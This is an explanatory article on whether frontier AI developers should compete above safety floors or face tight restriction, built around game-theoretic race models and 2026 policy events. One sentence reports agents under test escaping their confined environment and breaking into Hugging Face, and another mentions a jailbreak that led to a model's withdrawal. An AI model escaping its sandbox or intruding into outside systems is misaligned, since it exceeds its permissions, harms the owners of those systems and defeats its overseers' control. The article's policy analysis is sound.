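# Competition between AI developers under safety rules compared with tight restriction

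## What is being compared, and what counts as a better outcome?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A handful of these companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and people disagree about whether they can do so safely. Some people think AI goes best when developers compete freely above a safety floor, a minimum standard for safety practices or results that every developer must meet. Others think competition will weaken any such standard, so governments need tight restriction, meaning rules that limit who may develop frontier models, how fast they may do so, or whether anyone may do so at all.

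The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 31,000 people have signed. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. They wanted the time used to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. No such pause followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Models have since become agents, which carry out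 long tasks with little supervision. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had got out of their confined environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (NDTV, 2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for development to be slowed or suspended, that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned in July, and that the heads of rival laboratories endorsed pacing on 12 September. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

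### The developers

Five American companies count as frontier developers in December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. The first three trade the lead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard that combines many tests. Fable 5.2 scored 65, but only at its most expensive setting. One setting down, "everyone is tied at 62", the blogger Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI had by then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about a twentieth of the cost per task, according to OpenAI's own figures, relayed in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Google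 held first place on the index within two months of a September judgment by the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. It also estimated that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

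A developer that stops alone for a few months will probably be behind at least two rivals when it resumes. If all the American developers stopped for six months while the Chinese ones continued at their usual rate, most of the average gap between the two groups would close.

### A scale of regimes

The rules that a government might set for these companies form a scale, running from the most freedom for a developer to the least.

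Unregulated competition is the least restrictive regime. Developers answer to customers, courts and general law, but to no rule written for frontier AI. Government can also support this regime by blocking other rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold $42 billion in broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considered too restrictive, and set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 148*. Voluntary promises, however demanding, also belong near this end of the range. In September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI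 Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

Competition above a safety floor begins where such duties become law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with the law and keeps a separate safety policy of its own. Under the regime, a company can do more than the minimum, and once it has met it, can train the next model as fast as it likes.

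A government could go one step further and add a limit on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines such a law, which remains a proposal. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. They would also face "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. The speed limits are the new element, because a developer could pass every audit and still have to wait.

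Under a floor, a developer may go ahead unless it breaks a rule, whereas licensing requires it to get an authority's agreement first. Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, and the Future of Life Institute called for AI licensing in an open letter in October 2023. In June 2026, the US government temporarily forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 without a licensing statute. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this happened three days after the model's release, when officials learned of a jailbreak, a way round its safeguards. The withdrawal showed that a frontier model could be on sale only while the government tolerated it.

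Moratoriums are at the tight end of the range. The 2023 letter proposed a short one with a fixed minimum length and a technical threshold, GPT-4. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025 and more than 134,000 people have signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The prohibition would have no set end date and would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it.

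"Competition under safety rules" and "tight restriction" are therefore regions of this scale, and each covers a wide range of policies. A duty to publish a safety framework and a duty to host embedded evaluators are both floors, though they would cost a developer very different amounts. A six-month pause and an indefinite ban are both moratoriums. The regions also overlap in the middle. A licence that an agency must grant to anyone who passes a published test is close to a floor. A floor so high that only two companies can afford to meet it works like a licence, because it determines who may develop frontier models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. That body might begin as a floor and later become a cap on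 speed.

Amodei's position shows why single labels are misleading. He opposes a moratorium, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but in the same essay he asks for legal limits on speed, so part of his plan counts as tight restriction.

### Two developers and a payoff table

Both camps accept that a developer's choices can hurt people who never deal with it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault, which could have endangered pedestrians as well as the drivers who had chosen the cars. A company will tend to spend too little on preventing harm to the pedestrians, because they are not customers who can take their money elsewhere. The hazard externality in AI is the part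 of the risk created by one developer's speed that falls on everybody else, including rival developers.

Competition can lower or raise safety standards. In a race to the bottom, one company cuts testing to gain time, and its rivals do the same because they expect to fall behind otherwise. In a race to the top, rivals raise their standards because customers, staff or the public reward the safest company. Amodei gives recruitment as an example. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

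A small table with invented numbers shows what determines which of the two is better. Developers A and B each choose to be cautious and spend time on safety, or to race. In each cell, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers, A and B, each choose between caution and racing. If B is cautious, A gets 3 from caution and 4 from racing, because arriving first brings a lasting gain, called the first-mover advantage. If B races, A gets 0 from caution and 1 from racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both race. Each ends up with 1 and no lead, when both could have had 3 by being cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would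 prefer that neither defected.

If racing against a cautious rival brings 2 instead of 4 for both A and B, and the other payoffs stay the same, a company that expects its rival to be cautious now prefers caution, which brings 3. Mutual caution is then stable, because neither company gains by switching to racing. Mutual racing is also stable, because caution against a racing rival still brings 0, while racing brings 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other.

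With the new numbers, a developer's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be cautious. Askell and her co-authors say caution is rational when its expected payoff, given the chance *p* that the rival is cautious, exceeds that of racing. Caution is now worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a developer should be cautious if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be cautious too. With the original 4 in place of the 2, racing is worth more even at *p* = 1, so trusting the rival would not make caution rational.

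A fine, a lawsuit or the loss of customers could lower the payoff of 4. The racer's own fear of disaster could be enough by itself. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this argument for rival companies and rival states. Suppose winning the race with a controllable superintelligence is worth *W*, catastrophe is a loss of *D*, and *q* is the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get nothing. If only one side builds, its expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer mutual restraint at any risk above 10 per cent.

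The threshold for restraint depends mostly on how much a leader values winning relative to how much he dreads catastrophe. One reader of the essay objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning about as highly as he dreads catastrophe, which would put the threshold at 50 per cent. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Taken at face value, that estimate is high enough to justify restraint under the original valuation but not under the reader's. Restraint also requires both developers to put the risk above their thresholds. A developer that thinks the risk is 2 per cent will race, and in this model its rival then does better by racing too, however frightened it is.

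The regimes on the scale change different parts of the table. Penalties for falling below a floor reduce the reward for racing, and embedded evaluators raise *p* by letting each company check on the other. A licence or a moratorium removes the racing row if governments can enforce it. The table is crude, because caution comes in degrees and companies face each other repeatedly. Formal models of AI races add other features, such as how far apart the companies are.

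### Three measures of outcome

The payoffs above are those of developers. For everyone else, the measures that matter in comparing regimes are the probability of catastrophe, the speed and spread of benefits, and how widely power is distributed.

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a lost war or worse, such as from an AI system its makers can no longer control or a biological weapon built with a model's help. Nobody can observe its probability directly, so the evidence comes from incidents, test results and the care that companies visibly take. Benefits are easier to see. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. For such patients, it matters both how soon a cure arrives and how many people can afford it. Power covers how many companies and states control frontier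 models, and whether anyone else can check or replace them.

A regime can do well on one measure and badly on another because the same feature often drives both. Open-weight release, for example, makes capable models available to anyone with the hardware, which spreads benefits and reduces the power of a few companies but also gives attackers access. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that researchers used one such model, GLM 5.3, to turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Licensing leaves fewer developers to watch, so a regulator may catch more of the dangerous models, but it also gives licence holders a protected position and the regulator a veto over a technology that everyone uses. When Amodei proposed pacing in September, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* attacked it as an attempt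 to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", a self-interested complaint that still identifies a real drawback.

A catastrophe would also destroy AI's benefits, so a delay that makes catastrophe less likely can increase the expected benefits. Suppose AI would bring fifty years of equal yearly gains. A one-year delay would lose 2 per cent of them, and would make up for that loss in expected benefits if it lowered the probability of losing everything by about two percentage points. The calculation does not account for who is alive in each year, and a patient who dies during the delay gains nothing from the lower risk. It also leaves out the possibility that a rival state uses the year to move ahead. That possibility is Amodei's main reason for refusing a pause, but it matters much less to someone who expects whoever develops the AI first to lose control of it.

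## Why would competition lead a developer to spend less on safety?

The payoff table gave each developer only two options, caution and racing. In practice, a developer decides how much computing power, staff and money to devote to safety, how fast to push its research, and how long to test a model before release. Economists and philosophers have modelled these decisions since at least 2013. The companies in their models are imaginary, so the results are not evidence about how OpenAI or Google behaves. The models help show what must be true for a self-interested company to choose less safety than it would without rivals, and which of those conditions matters most.

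### A race that only one team can win

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

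A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability *s* and the team would have lost *e* by coming second. The price is a greater chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and that costs ε/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the price:

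*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. When µ = 1 and enmity (*e*) = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60 per cent. A higher µ also helps, because skill then determines who wins and a team gains little by reducing safety.

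The teams are less safe when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33 per cent, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42 per cent. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, the highest level at which the team behind has no reason to cut its own safety and overtake. A leader with a small lead therefore takes few precautions, which is a concern in an industry where three companies keep replacing one another in first place.

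Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formula gives a 3 per cent risk for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. So even in this early model, whether more competitors mean more danger depends on what they know and how much they can gain by skimping on safety.

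### More companies and the same resources

In that model's score, safety slows a developer down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models safety as one of two uses for a firm's scarce resources. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm's progress.

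Moving money from safety to speed lets any firm reach AGI sooner, but a firm with rivals also raises its chance of getting there first, at their expense. Across the industry, these gains and losses cancel out because some firm wins in any case, but each firm considers only its own. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

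In the model, building AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that builds it only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI under control is worth 100 to the company that builds it, a catastrophe costs every company 200, and AGI causes a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time whoever builds it. Building it is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so a company with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it, a company that stays out faces the same 40 per cent chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize, which is worth −80. It would rather lose 20 than 80, so it enters the race. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists teach, Dziuda likewise explains that firms race because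 a catastrophe would reach them whether or not they are in the market. The school suggests that this could be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it, and why a company might sincerely want rules that also bind its rivals.

Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. In a small market, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because the firms can do more safety work alongside their capability research. Once the market passes the critical size, more resources raise the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore make a market of two or three developers more dangerous and a crowded market safer. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That is closer to licensing than to open competition above a safety floor, and it would leave power in fewer hands.

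### The price of a month

Neither model estimates how much slower a developer would go if it had no rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to do so. Its model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to spend on capability research. It spends another 5 per cent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all of them.

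Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, so each new level of capability arrives with better precautions, but it also keeps the existing, somewhat dangerous models in use for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*, and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over time. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent. In the main version of the model, *V* increases with the amount of compute used for research.

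A developer will accept another month of delay only if *V* is high enough, and Gan calls the required level the developer's hurdle. It can be derived by considering what one of *N* identical developers gains by arriving a month earlier than the rest.

A developer that releases a month earlier receives its money a month sooner, a proportional gain equal to the monthly discount rate, *r*. It also improves its chance of market leadership, a prize worth Π on top of the value *B* that every surviving company keeps. If the developer starts level with its *N* − 1 rivals, it wins with probability 1/*N*. A month's lead raises that probability by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*², where κ measures how much winning the prize depends on arriving early. Multiplying this increase by Π and dividing by the developer's expected total, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional gain of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is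 the prize's share of the value of the whole industry.

Against this gain stands the added danger. A month's delay by one developer out of *N* lowers the industry's hazard by *V*/*N*. All *N* companies are safer as a result, but the developer that waits counts only the benefit to itself, and this is the hazard externality. It accepts the month if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle:

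*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Now suppose a common rule limits every competing developer equally. They all slow down together, the hazard falls by the full *V*, and nobody's chance of the prize changes. The month is worthwhile for them whenever *V* ≥ *r*.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and Π at three times *B*. A developer one year ahead of a rival then has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning. The table gives the hurdle and the resulting pace and risk for two, three and four developers.

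| Developers | *Nr* (% a month) | κ(*N* − 1)π (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the model, three racing developers complete the takeoff period in 18 months. Under the common rule that would maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. That rule is close to a moratorium because it allows only 0.06 per cent of compute for capability research, although the number of chips keeps growing, so even this share is eventually enough to complete the takeoff. A milder rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months leads to a 30-month takeoff and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

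The risk column depends on Gan's assumption that, at any given pace, the industry is equally dangerous however many companies it contains. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies don't necessarily race harder as their number grows. Total risk still rose with each added company in the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

### What the calculation assumes

Gan took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on research, as the example requires. Because both figures are assumed inputs, the model cannot show that a race would take 18 months or how likely it is to end in disaster. If companies would go that fast despite so much danger, the model can be used to estimate how strongly the prize must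 motivate them and how much they would slow down without it.

If the prize no longer depends on speed, but developers still count only part of the danger their research creates, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent. Removing the contest in this way closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. If each developer first has to count all the danger its own research creates, the risk falls to 33 per cent with the contest still running, and removing the contest after that closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every reward for speed were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

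The contest matters less if the assumed danger is lower. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 per cent if it is counted second. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality explains more than half. Below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would make developers go faster than that. Surveys of AI researchers have put the median risk at 5 to 10 per cent, but Gan argues that the risk in a world already in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

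Someone who believes the high figure should first look for remedies that make arriving early less profitable, while someone who believes the low one has more reason to make developers pay for the danger they create, for instance through liability. A rule that only requires more safety spending doesn't reduce the reward for speed. In Gan's model, developers respond to such a rule by racing faster, which undoes part of its benefit.

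### One careful company, or shared research

If only one of the three developers adopts the strict limit of 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the limit would bring if it applied to all three. A looser limit of 5 per cent achieves a similar fraction.

In UChicago Harris's more hopeful account, a company that can convincingly commit to moving cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step back by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what the losers keep, and by speeding up if it is small. The main calculation is exactly on the boundary between these cases, where rivals respond only to a large act of restraint. Both models allow some benefit from leading by example,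 but Gan's gives little reason to rely on it, especially since the cautious company would gain by breaking its promise.

Full publication works much better in the model. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, no company can get ahead, and the contest disappears. Each company's research then moves every developer forward, so it brings the company's own arrival closer and raises the shared danger in the same proportion. As under the common rule, the hurdle falls to *r* and developers slow to the same pace, but no regulator has to set it.

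This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where Armstrong and colleagues found that teams became more reckless as they learned more about each other. Those teams, however, learn how far ahead or behind they are and can still change their position, whereas companies in Gan's case receive the findings themselves, so they have no lead left to compete for. In practice, companies publish their work after a delay and keep some of it private, which restores part of the competition. Rivals abroad can also read what they publish, which is the usual reason for refusing to publish, but Gan's model leaves out foreign developers.

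### Releasing too early and waiting too long

A developer can also save on safety by cutting its tests short. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a new AI system ready and two periods in which to sell it. Each firm can release at once, or test during the first period and release in the second. A safe system earns a profit in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one does harm, and the firm pays some compensation before withdrawing it. If only one firm releases in the first period and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues expect this advantage because users supply data that improve the system, a better system helps its makers develop the next one, and customers find it hard to switch.

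An example using their formulas shows how the advantage leads to premature release. Suppose each system has a 52 per cent chance of being unsafe, testing would reveal every fault, and an unsafe release costs as much as a safe one earns in a period. An immediate release then loses 0.04 of that amount on average (0.48 − 0.52). Two firms acting together would wait, because they would learn nothing from a release that they couldn't learn from testing.

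When firms act separately, each also considers its future market share. If the two systems are moderately likely to have the same faults, both turn out safe about 36 per cent of the time. A firm that releases first keeps 70 per cent of the market, compared with 50 per cent under an even split, so its expected gain is 0.36 × 0.2, or about 0.07. This is more than the expected loss of 0.04, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. As a result, they release at the same time and neither has a lead.

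If the first mover would keep only 60 per cent, the gain is a little under 0.04, and a firm will wait as long as it expects its rival to wait. If the rival releases, following it becomes worthwhile, because the firms would share the early market and therefore the expected loss, which drops to 0.02 each. This is another stag hunt, and Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. At 55 per cent the gain is too small for either firm to release early, so both finish their tests.

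Competition can also make developers wait too long to release a system. Suppose that tests often miss faults and that two firms' systems are so alike that a fault in one almost certainly means a fault in the other. The best test available to each firm is then to let its rival release first and see what happens, so each has a reason to wait. Sometimes neither releases, even though they would earn more in total if both did. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the typical outcome changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the risk is very high, neither firm would release early even if they coordinated.

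"Excessive" here means excessive for the firms' joint profits. If a catastrophe would greatly harm people outside the firms, and the two periods matter about equally, society is best off when neither firm releases in the first period. A company that waits, for selfish reasons, to learn from its rival's mistakes may then be doing what the public would want.

Two features limit how well the model applies to frontier AI. It assumes that an unsafe system does no further damage once it is withdrawn, which would not be true of a system that had escaped its makers' control. The firms in the model also decide only when to release. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out spending on safety, so their results concern how long firms test and do not directly address safety budgets.

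### How much depends on the prize, the shared danger and the trade-off

In all these models, much of the risk comes from the winner's lasting reward. Halving Gan's κ lowers the risk in the three-way race from 75 to 49 per cent, and doubling it raises the risk to 81 per cent. Sharing the prize also lowers the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a pledge by every developer to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The losers value those causes too, so coming second is less bad for them. Suppose *e* = 1, developers pledge half the prize, and they regard a donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625. For two developers who know each other's capabilities, with µ = 1, the chance of disaster drops from 67 to 49 per cent. Bova and colleagues also found that developers gain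 most from signing the pledge when the race is most dangerous.

Events in 2026 raise some doubt about how long the prize for winning would last. First place has changed hands within weeks, and open-weight models have followed the best closed ones by about four months. In Gan's model, a developer three months ahead of two level rivals has only slightly more than a 38 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. But a company's decisions depend on what its leaders expect, and they may expect the final lead to be worth far more than any so far. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, correcting the overestimate would slow developers down even if no law changed.

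The prospect of a catastrophe that strikes every company may not make them more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if a company will suffer the catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it, the danger cancels out of the decision to race and only the fear of coming second remains. That holds when the rival is certain to go ahead and is just as dangerous. In Gan's model, one developer's pace does change the total danger, so the developer still takes some of the danger into account, and would give it more weight if whoever was at fault bore the whole cost. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that when companies can watch and respond to each other, a high shared risk can sustain mutual pacing, though less easily if they hide their capabilities.

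All this assumes that safety work slows a developer down. Under Armstrong's scoring rule, each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. Competition would encourage that kind of safety work, because its benefit to the team would make up for the lost time. The models apply to the remaining precautions, which customers do not notice or which guard against dangers that appear only after the race is over.

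Delay is not always safe. If safety researchers in Gan's model learn nothing as time passes, an extra month of delay has negative value at every pace, because it only prolongs exposure to the models already in use. Neither racing developers nor developers under a common rule would then choose to slow down. The case for restraining competition therefore depends on what people would do with the extra time, as well as on how hard the companies are racing.

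## When can competition make developers safer?

In most models of an AI race, a precaution takes time or money and brings the developer no reward from anyone else. But competition can encourage precautions if customers, recruits or the public reward careful developers. Amodei gave this "race to the top" argument in November 2026 as the reason Anthropic exists.

Amodei says Anthropic can lower the risk from other companies' models as well as its own. Rivals can adopt its safety techniques once it publishes them, and its public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract recruits, which gives rivals a reason to adopt the same practices. Amodei compares these pressures to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because companies respond to them without coordination. He calls the pressures very strong, although he says of customers and the press only that they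 sometimes have the same effect as recruits.

The prisoner's dilemma in the payoff table shows how strongly staff and customers would have to favor cautious companies. Suppose that when one company races and the other is cautious, staff and customers worth 1.5 move from the racing company to the cautious one. Racing against a cautious rival then brings 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 each company gets when both are cautious. Caution against a racing rival brings 1.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 each gets when both race. Both companies therefore choose caution. If the staff and customers who move are worth less than 1, both companies still race.

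Amodei's admission that the leader also speeds up the whole field fits what Anthropic told investors in its share-sale prospectus. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the company argues that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the core business plan as recursive self-improvement and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic hopes to lead a race to the top, but it also has a commercial reason to push ahead with the process that Amodei's proposed speed limits are meant to restrain.

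### What business customers would pay for

A business may want a safer model because accidents cost it money. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays the fine, while the provider pays nothing.

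The provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by gathering more data for safety training. The provider's data help every agency but suit each agency's work less well than its own data. The provider invests first. Each agency then negotiates an access fee, adds its own safety data if that is worthwhile, and competes for travellers. A safer model saves an agency money, so the agency will pay more for it, which gives the provider a reason to invest.

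As an invented example, suppose that there are 20 agencies, that each unit of data costs 1, and that *n* units from the provider save each agency from gathering √*n* units itself. If the provider gathers 25 units, each agency saves 5, for a total of 100. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription fee, the provider captures half of that saving, so it spends 25 and earns 50. If it gathered 100 units, the agencies would save 200, but the provider's half would only cover the cost of the data. The provider's profit is highest at 25 units, but the industry as a whole would gain most from 100.

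The provider underinvests because it pays for all the data it gathers but keeps only part of the benefit. With 40 agencies, it would gather 100 units, because more customers would pay towards the same data. The underinvestment makes safety more expensive, because each agency has to gather data that the provider could have gathered once for all of them, but it does not make the finished chatbots less safe as long as the agencies still add data of their own.

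Competition between the agencies also leads them to spend more on safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take travellers from its rivals, and it ignores their matching losses when deciding how much to spend. With five agencies whose services are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), reducing accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that does it as to the industry. The desire to take business from rivals makes developers rush in the racing models, but it makes these agencies invest in safety because an agency itself suffers when something goes wrong.

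Fiercer competition does not always help, because it also reduces profits and gives the agencies less reason to invest in general. If the agencies pay by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, the provider invests less as the agencies' services become more alike.

Tsoy also models competition between providers and finds that when customers can threaten to switch, fees fall but investment in safety stays the same. The pressure for safety in this model therefore comes from customers' losses, and having more developers does not add to it. A customer that switches to an open-weight model will generally end up with less safety, because it loses the benefit of the provider's work.

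Tsoy considers errors that happen often enough for more training data to reduce them, and leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency that uses an AI model will pay to avoid a fine, but it has much less reason to pay to reduce the chance that someone else uses the same model to build a weapon.

### Whether buyers choose the safer model

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has said businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that he has credited Anthropic's commercial success to its work on safety. *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, an article by the analyst firm Futurum Group, likewise describes the reliability and security of AI platforms as under intense scrutiny. But unreliable or insecure models hurt the buyer directly, so a business can insist on reliability and security without paying to protect anyone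 else from harm.

Customers appear to move quickly to new models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A newer model may be both safer and more capable, so this figure doesn't show whether customers switched for safety or for capability.

According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic also told investors that its precautions might let less careful rivals improve their models faster. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. Companies list many remote possibilities in a prospectus, so neither warning is strong evidence. Together they suggest that Anthropic expects safety failures to drive customers away but is less sure that extra caution will attract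 any.

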